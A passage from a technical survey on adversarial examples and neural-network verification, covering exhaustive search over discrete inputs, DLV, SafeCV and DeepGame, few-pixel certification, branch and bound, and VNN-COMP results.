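| 1 | 2.0 × 10^5 | 2 seconds | 1.7 × 10^10 | 2 days |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2.3 days | 1.5 × 10^20 | 47 million years |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 425 years | 8.4 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^17 years |

Some networks take only a few numbers as input. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and engineers have used small neural networks to compress its large table of scores for each manoeuvre. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, added a layer that rounds these to the values in the table, which has 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed.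 The network behind that layer can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs.

They trained two networks of this kind and ran each on the full list using one processor core. The smaller took 0.384 seconds and the larger 0.866. Those runs are enough to check any safety rule about which advice the network should give for which inputs. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal computation, needed 171 seconds to check one rule on the larger network. Enumeration also avoids the rounding errors that lead some verifiers to wrong answers. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) notes that the method works for networks of any size with any type of layer, since it only has to run the network.

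The method is practical only when the number of inputs is small. With ten inputs of this kind instead of five, the list would have 7 × 10^11 entries. Testing them all at the larger network's speed would take about nine days, and with fifteen inputs it would take 20,000 years.

### Text

Text is discrete, so any limit on its length makes the number of candidates finite. The usual approach gives each word a set of allowed replacements and treats every combination as a candidate. *S-GBT* (2026), for example, builds each set from the nearest words in an embedding space, where words with similar meanings lie close together. The number of candidates is the product of the set sizes, where each set includes the original word.

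If ten words in a sentence have four synonyms each, there are 5^10 versions of the sentence, just under ten million. At 100,000 queries per second, a classifier can be tested on all of them in 98 seconds. If thirty words have four synonyms each, there are 5^30 versions, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 300 million years. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word in IMDB film reviews. The median review had 10^31 versions, and the review with the most had 10^271.

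The numbers grow faster when the attacker can use any token (a word or piece of a word) that the model recognises. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, changing one token gives a million candidates, which take ten seconds to test. Changing two gives about 5 × 10^11 and takes 55 days, and changing three takes 45,000 years. An attacker who can append 20 tokens of their choice to a language model's prompt has 50,000^20 options, about 10^94. Large language models also run far more slowly than small classifiers, and somebody has to judge each response.

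Even a search over single-word changes can be slow when there are many texts. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) calculates the number of candidates as the sentence length times the vocabulary size, and tests the most promising ones first to save time. Exact answers are still possible for single-word changes. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proved that some texts keep their label when any one word is replaced with any other, whether or not the result makes sense.

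Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, enumerated larger sets. Their classifiers labelled film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. In one experiment, an attacker could make up to three typing errors, each replacing a letter with a particular neighbour on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so there are 26 ways to make one error, 325 ways to make two and 2,600 ways to make three, or 2,951 in all. The largest set for any test sentence had 1,436,026 members.

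After testing every member of every set, Huang and colleagues knew the exact robust accuracy. They could then see how far HotFlip, a gradient-based attack on text, had overestimated it:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typing errors | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| On HotFlip's adversarial examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
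| For provable robustness | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The network trained on HotFlip's examples looked the most robust under HotFlip, but nearly two-thirds of the sentences it appeared to classify robustly had an adversarial version that HotFlip had missed. One of the missed examples changed "seen" to "sern". Bastani and colleagues had found the same kind of overfitting in image classifiers, but without knowing the true robustness values.

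HotFlip's error was much smaller when the attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms. The largest set of candidate inputs then had only 5,136 members, and the network trained on HotFlip's examples scored 76.8% under HotFlip's attack and 74.6% under exhaustive search. This is consistent with attacks missing more adversarial examples when there are more candidates, although the two experiments also used different kinds of network input.

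Huang and colleagues found exhaustive testing impractical for four or more typing errors, or for six or more synonyms. On news articles, which were longer, they had to stop at two typing errors.

### A large set is not always a hard one

The nearest adversarial example can be easy to find even when there are this many candidates. A linear classifier for MNIST has just as many candidates as a neural network, up to 41^784 at k = 20, yet the method from the first section finds the worst one by choosing the worst setting for each of the 784 pixels separately. A text classifier that adds up a score for each word is just as easy to attack. Even for the review with 10^271 versions, an attacker only has to pick the worst of at most nine options for each word.

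In a neural network, the effect of one pixel can depend on all the others, so the best value for each pixel can no longer be chosen separately. But a network is still a known sequence of calculations, which an algorithm can use to deal with many candidates at once. Huang and colleagues computed upper and lower limits on each unit's output that hold for every allowed version of a sentence. This takes as much computation as two forward passes, however many versions there are. The limits are usually too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network, but they work well on networks trained to keep them tight.

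Searches over changed pixels have made similar progress. An MNIST image has 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, and each additional pixel multiplies the number of sets by about a hundred, according to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024). Its method avoids checking the sets one by one by proving that no change to a larger group of pixels alters the label. One proof for a group of 30 pixels covers all 142,506 sets of five within it.

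*FocusBranch* (Deng, He et al., 2026) combines this idea with the easy linear case. It replaces the network's margin with a linear function that never exceeds it. The program finds the function's lowest value when any five pixels can change by calculating the largest drop each pixel can cause and adding up the top five. If this lowest value is positive, the image is robust. If not, the program splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. At five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average.

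*SAFER* (2020) states that without further information about a text classifier's structure, deciding whether it is robust requires examining every candidate sentence. The enormous number of candidates rules out only a search that ignores this structure and tests candidates one at a time.

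## Searching a region exhaustively by dividing it into steps

A search that takes larger steps through the region needs fewer queries, but it must rule out changes of label between neighboring test points. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues worked out when a search in steps can rule out such changes. They implemented the method in a program called DLV (Deep Learning Verification) and tested it on networks whose inputs ranged from two numbers to full-size photographs.

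### Manipulations and ladders

A manipulation turns one point into another nearby, for instance by raising some pixel values by a fixed step and lowering others. In DLV, each chosen coordinate can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, so a point with two coordinates has eight manipulations. Each one spans a box with the old point at one corner and the new point at the opposite corner. The boxes must surround the old point so that the search can leave it in every direction.

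A ladder is a path of such steps that starts at the original input and ends when the next step would leave the region. A set of ladders is complete if it branches into every available manipulation at every point, which makes it a tree. The set is covering if the boxes along all its ladders fill the region. If the label does not change along any ladder, Huang and colleagues call the network safe with respect to the manipulations.

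That kind of safety applies only to the points that the ladders visit. The one-input network from the first section assigns one class between x = 0.5 and about 1.17, and the other class everywhere else. Suppose we search the region within 1 of x = 0.3 in steps of 1. The search visits −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, which all have the same label, although a third of the region has the other one. With steps of 0.5, the search would also visit 0.8 and find the other label.

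A manipulation is minimal if no stop along the way has a label that differs from the labels at both ends. The step from 0.3 to 0.8 is minimal, but the step from 0.3 to 1.3 is not, because a stop at 0.8 has a different label.

Huang and colleagues prove that a complete and covering search with minimal manipulations finds an adversarial example whenever the region contains one. If the search found no change of label but the region contained an adversarial example y, then y would lie in one of the boxes, because they cover the region. Both ends of the manipulation that spans that box would have the original label and y would not, so the manipulation would not be minimal, contradicting the assumption.

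It is hard to know whether a manipulation is minimal, because this depends on the labels inside the box, which the search is meant to determine. With 8-bit images, changing a single pixel value by one level is always minimal, because no image lies in between. But a search in such steps visits every image in the region, which is why Huang and colleagues call it impractical.

### Making the search smaller

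DLV therefore starts with coarse steps and refines them layer by layer. An image produces a list of activations (unit outputs) at each layer, and DLV can search around those instead of the pixels. At each new layer, it looks for smaller steps that divide each step from the previous layer, so that it tests points the earlier search skipped. The new region must also cover the old one when DLV maps it back. If both conditions hold exactly, safety with respect to the finer steps implies safety with respect to the coarser ones. DLV chooses suitable regions and steps with Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints.

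Meeting the conditions exactly led to tiny steps and unacceptable running times, so DLV uses an approximate match between layers. The proof that safety carries over from one layer to the other then no longer applies. Even an exact match would not show that the final steps are minimal, and if they are not, DLV can still miss an adversarial example. Some combinations of hidden-layer activations correspond to no image, so when DLV finds a change in a hidden layer, it tries to reconstruct an image and discards the combination if it can't.

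Hidden layers can have far more coordinates than the image, so DLV searches only some of a layer's units. It picks the units whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that these carry the clearest information, and holds the others fixed. Any guarantee then covers only changes to the selected units. This leaves out many changes to the image, since changing one pixel usually affects many units, including ones DLV did not select.

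Finally, DLV divides the selected units into small groups, called features, and assumes that the groups act independently. If the groups contain d₁, …, dₘ units with two settings each, DLV can search 2^d₁ + … + 2^dₘ combinations instead of 2^(d₁+…+dₘ). In the MNIST experiment, DLV selected up to 150 units in groups of five. Searching 150 units jointly would involve about 10^45 combinations, while searching the thirty groups separately involves 32 each, or 960 in all.

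If the features interact, separate searches can miss an adversarial example that requires changing several of them together. Suppose two units u and v start at 0 and can rise to 1, and the margin is

1 − 2·max(0, u + v − 1)

Raising either unit alone leaves the margin at 1, but raising both lowers it to −1 and changes the label. A single ReLU unit in the next layer can cause this, so independence is a strong assumption for an ordinary network.

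### What DLV could search in practice

In the clearest demonstration, Huang and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. They searched a square extending 1 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11), in steps of 1. All nine test points had the same label, so the network counted as safe with respect to these steps, even though the label changes inside the square. DLV then searched two units in the first hidden layer with finer steps and found a point with the other label. A plain grid with a few thousand points would probably have found one too, but a grid needs too many points to be practical as the number of inputs grows.

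For the MNIST network, DLV searched at most 150 of the 21,632 units in the first layer. It usually found a label change by altering fewer than 100 of them, which took up to several minutes on a laptop. When limited to 40 units, it sometimes worked through every layer and reported the network safe.

The largest test used VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. DLV searched up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million units in VGG16's second layer, about 0.6%. It changed the label of one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 units, and reported another sign safe after searching the full 20,000. In this test and the MNIST one, DLV worked through the features in a single fixed order, which Huang and colleagues call single-path search. This leaves most ladders unexplored, so "safe" here means only that this search found no misclassification.

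*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes DLV as guaranteed to find any misclassification that exists and as able to scale to VGG16. Each claim has some basis, but no experiment achieved both the guarantee and that scale at once.

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks on 500 MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to choose a few influential pixels and changes those. DLV again used single-path search:

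| Method | Setting | Success rate | Average L2 distance | Average L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | budget 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | budget 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM | budget 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | up to 75 units | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | up to 150 units | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | up to 450 units | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | pixel change 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
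| JSMA | pixel change 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances appear to be averages per pixel, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ordinary L2 distance of 2.8. They are averaged over successful attempts only, so the fairest comparison is between the settings that succeeded on nearly every image. In those settings, JSMA found the closest adversarial examples, followed by DLV and then FGSM. FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per image, and JSMA took about ten, but it searched for all ten classes in that time.

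DLV can also try the features in many different orders, which Huang and colleagues call multi-path search. On one image of a 7, multi-path search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for JSMA. On a stop sign, DLV took about 20 minutes to find a change that made a network classify the sign as a speed limit of 30. Huang and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

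### Playing the search as a game

Multi-path search needs a way to decide which orders to try first. DLV used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, and two later tools developed the idea. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduces the first, SafeCV, which treats the search as a game between two players. One player picks a distinctive part of the image, located by a standard image-processing algorithm that doesn't use the network. The other picks pixels there and makes them lighter or darker. If the players cooperate perfectly, they reach the nearest adversarial example that the available steps allow. The game needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients or access to its layers.

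Each node in the game tree is a partly altered image. The program walks down the tree to a leaf, adds the possible next changes below it, and from each of these plays random moves until the label changes or the image is too far from the original. It then records the resulting distance at every node along the path. In DeepGame, the second tool, Wu and colleagues give each branch the weight

d·n/r + √(2 ln N / n)

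where d is the largest distance allowed, n is the number of visits to the branch, r is the sum of the distances it has produced, and N is the number of visits to the node above. The first term favours branches that have led to close adversarial examples, and the second favours branches that the program has rarely tried.

The search is certain to find the best result once it expands the whole tree. Wicker and colleagues estimate the tree's size at roughly 1000^20, or 10^60, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50,000^100, or about 10^470, for large photographs. In practice the program stops after a time limit or when its best result has not improved for a while, and the distance it returns is an upper bound on ρ, as with any other attack.

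A complete search of the tree would still cover only the points on a grid. To rule out adversarial examples between these points, Wicker and colleagues require a step of at most 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is a Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest difference in the network's confidence between two inputs with different labels. For a continuous network, this difference has no positive minimum, because two real-valued inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together and so have almost the same confidence. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from training and test images, but that does not give a proof.

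As an attack, SafeCV was fast even on a network with 37,632 inputs that had won a contest for recognising traffic lights in dashboard photographs. It changed the network's classification by altering 4.85 input values on average, and took 0.3 seconds per image. On 500 images that the network had not labelled green, SafeCV changed every label to green.

DeepGame also computes a lower bound on ρ, using a second search algorithm, A*. For each altered image, A* adds the distance already travelled to the least distance that could remain to an adversarial example, which is the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. It always continues from the image with the smallest total. Once it has explored everything up to some distance without finding an adversarial example, none on the grid can be closer than that.

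After several iterations on one MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound on the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example was 2.84 and the lower bound was 0.012. The upper bound is about the size of turning eight black pixels white, and the lower bound is about the size of changing nine pixels by one level out of 255. The bounds moved slowly because a single A* iteration could take hours once the tree had grown. When Wu and colleagues let the search change more of the image but kept the number of iterations the same, the gap between the bounds widened.

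Wu and colleagues also make the players compete. The first player now picks the parts of the image that are hardest to exploit, so the result measures how much an attacker must change the image when someone else chooses where to change it. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, divided into ten parts, the bounds after three iterations were 0.48 and 1.75.

### Limiting the number of changed pixels

The gap closes much faster when distance means the number of changed pixels, also called the Hamming distance or L0. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) search all sets of t pixels, starting at t = 1 and increasing t by one each time. For each set, they test a grid of values and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. Graphics processors can test many of these inputs at once. If no change to t pixels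 alters the label, t is a lower bound. To find an upper bound, they apply the most damaging changes one at a time until the label changes, then undo any that were unnecessary.

With ten values per pixel, an MNIST image needs 7,840 tests at t = 1, about 31 million at t = 2 and 80 billion at t = 3. Ruan and colleagues searched up to t = 3 on a network for images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, but only up to t = 2 for full-size images. For one small image, chosen as a hard case, the gap between the bounds fell from 26 pixels at t = 1 to one pixel at t = 2. Over 5,300 small images, the estimated average robustness was 1.97 pixels at t = 1, close to the final value of 2.1.

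The lower bound holds only if the grid is fine enough that nothing changes between its values, which again requires a Lipschitz constant or a test of all 256 levels. The bound can also fail because the procedure checks the label only at the grid point where confidence in the correct class falls furthest. With three or more classes, this can miss an adversarial example. For example, confidence in the correct class might fall to 40% at one point and still be the highest because the rest is spread evenly among the other classes, but fall only to 45% at another point where another class reaches 50%. Checking the label at every grid point would fix this with little extra computation, since the network has already classified them all.

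In the published version, which calls the tool DeepTRE, Ruan and colleagues also tested five large photograph classifiers on one image, with t = 1. AlexNet's classification changed when two pixels were altered, and the bounds met. The estimate for VGG16 was 15 pixels, but this is the midpoint between the bounds, and a search with t = 1 can prove robustness to only one altered pixel.

Wu and colleagues compared these tools as attacks on 1,000 test images from each collection, along with JSMA and a gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner:

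| Method | Pixels changed, MNIST | Seconds per image | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.1 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| DeepTRE | 10.9 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| DLV | 13.0 | 180.8 | 3.5 | 157.7 |
| SafeCV | 28.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 26.3 |
| JSMA | 33.9 | 3.2 | 19.6 | 0.8 |

DeepGame changed fewer pixels than the Carlini–Wagner attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while DeepTRE changed fewer on CIFAR-10 but more on MNIST. Searching in steps can therefore produce good upper bounds. For this test, however, Wu and colleagues ran A* with an overestimate of the remaining distance, which finds adversarial examples sooner but no longer provides a lower bound.

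Newer programs for studying few-pixel changes prove robustness for whole sets of images instead of testing the images individually. Shapira and colleagues cover many sets of five pixels with one proof about a group of 30. The proof is harder than necessary because it must hold even when all 30 pixels change at once.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reduces this excess. It measures each pixel's change as a fraction of its largest possible change in that direction, and requires the fractions to sum to at most five. This gives the smallest convex set that contains every allowed change, and standard verification methods can handle it efficiently. Using this set made the leading few-pixel verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on the hardest benchmarks. FocusBranch (Deng et al., 2026) continues this line of work.

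Most researchers have stopped trying to settle every case, except when only a few pixels change. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of provably robust networks, complete verification of ReLU networks is so hard that current work concentrates on incomplete methods, which can fail to prove a true statement.

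## Searching the linear regions of a network instead of its inputs

A ReLU network divides its infinitely many real-valued inputs into finitely many linear regions. The network is linear within each region, so a linear program can find the nearest adversarial example there exactly, as Bastani and colleagues did for the region around the original image. Solving the program for every region and every wrong class, then keeping the smallest distance, gives the exact value of ρ.

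The one-input network from the first section has three regions. From x = 0.9, the nearest input with the other label is 0.9 away in the region below 0, about 0.4 away in the region from 0 to 1, and about 0.27 away in the region above 1. So ρ is about 0.27, the smallest of the three distances. The three calculations cover every real number and don't need a grid or a Lipschitz constant.

### Counting the regions

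A layer of 8 ReLUs has 2^8 = 256 patterns of active and inactive units. If the network has only two inputs, most of these patterns never occur. Each unit switches along a line in the input plane, and the k-th line crosses each earlier line at most once. It therefore passes through at most k existing regions and cuts each of them in two. Eight lines make at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 37

regions. The same total is 1 + 8 + 28: one region to start with, one for each line and one for each pair of lines. With d inputs the lines become hyperplanes, and a layer of n units makes at most

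1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. For eight units, the limit is 9 regions with one input, 37 with two and 93 with three. With eight or more inputs, all 256 patterns can occur. Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, often more than a layer has units, and then the formula rules out nothing.

Each additional layer can divide every region again. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, put the number of regions on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and up to n units in each hidden layer. The original ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. One of these layers can cut a region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so six layers allow about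 10^38 regions. That is far fewer than the 2^300 (about 10^90) on/off patterns of the 300 ReLUs, but too many to list.

Listing every region is practical only for very small networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) maximised the output of networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs by checking the corners of the regions, since a linear function on a region with flat sides is largest at a corner. In three dimensions, a corner is a point where three planes meet. The 32 planes where units switch and the six faces of the input box form 8,436 triples, which a computer can check quickly. With 784 inputs, the box has 1,568 faces and a corner needs 784 planes, so the same method would have to check about 10^480 combinations.

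### Branch and bound on a small network

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound to handle many regions at once. They compute a lower bound on the margin over all allowed inputs. If the bound is positive, the label can't change and the search ends. Otherwise, they pick a ReLU that could be in either state, split the problem into one case for each state, and bound each case separately.

Take a network with inputs x and y, three ReLU units

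a = max(0, x + y), b = max(0, x − y), c = max(0, y)

and the margin 3 − a − b + c. The original input is (0, 0) and the L∞ budget is 1, so x and y each range from −1 to 1. The simplest bound takes the worst value of each unit separately. Since a and b can each be as large as 2 and c can be as small as 0, the search goes as follows:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1 | split on a |
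| a inactive | 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 1 | discard as safe |
| a active | 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1 | split on b |
| a active, b inactive | 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1 | discard as safe |
| a active, b active | 3 − 2x + c ≥ 1 | discard as safe |

The first bound is too pessimistic because a reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and b reaches 2 only at (1, −1). When both units are active, their sum is 2x, which can't exceed 2. The three safe cases cover all six linear regions, and the search never has to split on c.

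If the constant in the margin is 1.5 instead of 3, the bound when a is inactive is −0.5, with the worst values at (1, −1). Running the network on that input also gives a margin of −0.5, so the input is an adversarial example and the search stops. The bound at the first step was −2.5, but no input produces that margin. A negative bound alone therefore doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, and the verifier has to find an actual input with a negative margin.

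Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both a and b gives a + b ≤ x + 2 ≤ 3. This raises the first bound in the original example from −1 to 0, while the true minimum is 1. If the constant had been 3.1 instead of 3, this bound would have completed the proof without any splits.

Once every unit has a fixed state, a linear program gives an exact answer, so the search always ends. In the worst case, it has to try all 2^N combinations of states for N units. A small perturbation budget shortens the search because many units can't change state within it and don't need to be split.

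### Three kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ mainly in how they compute bounds and choose splits. Reluplex, published in 2017, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a type of program that combines logical choices with arithmetic. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs by first ignoring the ReLU conditions, then repairing those that its current solution violates. It splits a unit only when repairs keep failing. The newer NeuralSAT also records combinations of unit states that have led to a dead end, so it can skip other branches containing them.

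Mixed-integer programming hands the same choices to a general-purpose optimiser. For a unit with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the output v satisfies

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·s, v ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

where s is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. The optimiser first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear program and gives a bound. It then branches by setting s to 0 or 1. With fractional s, these constraints allow v to rise exactly as high as the straight line in the example above.

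Bound-propagation verifiers carry linear upper and lower bounds through the network one layer at a time. These bounds are looser than those from a linear program over all the layers together, but they are much faster to compute, and a graphics processor can handle many cases in parallel. α,β-CROWN, the leading program of this type, uses gradient ascent to adjust the slopes of the bounds and adds the conditions from each split to them. It also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. If a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the range of an input instead of a ReLU.

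### Provably nearest adversarial examples

A complete verifier can measure how close an attack comes to the true minimum distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), using Reluplex on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units each. At the time, verifiers could handle only a few hundred units.

For each of ten images, they searched for the nearest image with each of the nine wrong labels, making 90 searches. Each search began with an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise a combination of distance and a penalty for not reaching the target label. A binary search with Reluplex then narrowed the range between zero and this example's distance to a width of at most 0.001 on the 0–1 scale.

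Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network with the same architecture that they had trained on adversarial examples from PGD. These are the averages for the searches that finished:

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Distance found by the attack | Proven minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
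| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

L1 searches were slower partly because measuring the distance required an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Only six finished on the ordinary network, too few to say much about the attack.

The attack usually found an adversarial example almost as close as the nearest one, but in many cases the nearest was 30% or 40% closer. In the worst cases, the gradient had first led away from the nearest example, as it does in the one-input network. Gradient descent found the nearest example when it started a small step towards it, but starting from random points did not help much.

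Thirty-five of the L∞ searches finished on both networks. In these, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. These minimum distances are proven, so no future attack can change the result for these images and networks. But in seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the distance, by an average of 12.8%.

The 35 cases may also not be typical. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the searches that finished but 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when an adversarial example was close. Over all 90 searches, the average distance to the nearest known adversarial example rose from 0.061 before adversarial training to 0.203 after it, a factor of 3.3, although most of the distances for the ordinary network are not proven to be minimal.

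The attack overestimated the minimum by about the same percentage on both networks. This suggests that training on PGD examples did more than make the network resist gradient attacks. Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, saw overfitting with L-BFGS.

### What verifiers can settle today

Verifiers now handle much larger networks. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives each program a network, a property to check and a time limit. The program must prove the property or produce a counterexample, which for a robustness property is an adversarial example. In 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding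 tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The overall percentage hides large differences between sets of problems. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
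| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly a third of the problems concern the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without these problems, α,β-CROWN's success rate falls to 91%. The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have fewer parameters than most of the image classifiers, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

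The choice of images also affects the results. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude images that a simple verifier could settle, so they are harder than a random sample. The selection for the transformers also excludes images on which PGD succeeded, which explains why α,β-CROWN found no counterexamples there.

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems (95%) in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). By 2026 the main track had gained several harder problem sets, so the small decline that year does not mean that verifiers got worse. On CIFAR-100, which used the same networks and time limit in both years but a new selection of images, α,β-CROWN's success rate rose from 64.5% to 80%. On TinyImageNet it rose only from 87.5% to 88.5%.

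### Why verifiers attack first

If an adversarial example exists within the budget, no valid bound can prove the image safe, and branch and bound may split many units before it finds the example. An attack may find it in seconds, so many verifiers run an attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails. An attack also helps to find the minimum distance, because a closer starting example leaves a smaller range to search, which is why Carlini and colleagues began with an attack.

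An entry called SuperSimple runs PGD, tries to prove the property with propagated bounds, and gives up without branching if neither works. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. On CIFAR-100 both programs found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN produced 127 proofs and SuperSimple none.

Attacks did much worse on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems in which the designers hid some counterexamples from methods such as PGD. SuperSimple found none of them and α,β-CROWN found 45. PGD's good record on the other sets therefore does not guarantee success on a new network.

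Images that neither an attack nor a verifier can settle leave a network's robust accuracy uncertain. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, each tested on 10,000 images. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%, and those alone would have taken about 35 days on one machine.

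At a budget of 2/255, one of the CIFAR-10 networks had a proven robust accuracy of 66.0%, with another 6.6% of images unsettled, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version had a lower proven accuracy, 60.3%, but 14.3% of images were unsettled, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. Because the ranges overlap, either network could be more robust. At 8/255, only 1.3% of images were unsettled for each network, so the true values are known to within about 1.3 percentage points.

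These ranges are only as reliable as the verifier. A claimed proof is harder to check than an adversarial example, so the competition generally accepts a proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample. In 2025, the verifier NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties. Other programs' counterexamples contradicted 19 of those proofs when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking them.

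Part of the difficulty is that computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 the organisers stopped letting counterexamples that were valid only within a tolerance overturn proofs, though they still gave points for them. In the longer term, they aim to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

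## Whether an exact search can avoid exponential cost

Branch and bound may have to try all 2^N combinations of states for a network's N ReLUs, though it usually needs far fewer. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, have asked whether a better exact method could always avoid exponential running time. They count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube.

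An adversarial example is easy to check once found. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems with this property, where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

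### A logic formula as a network

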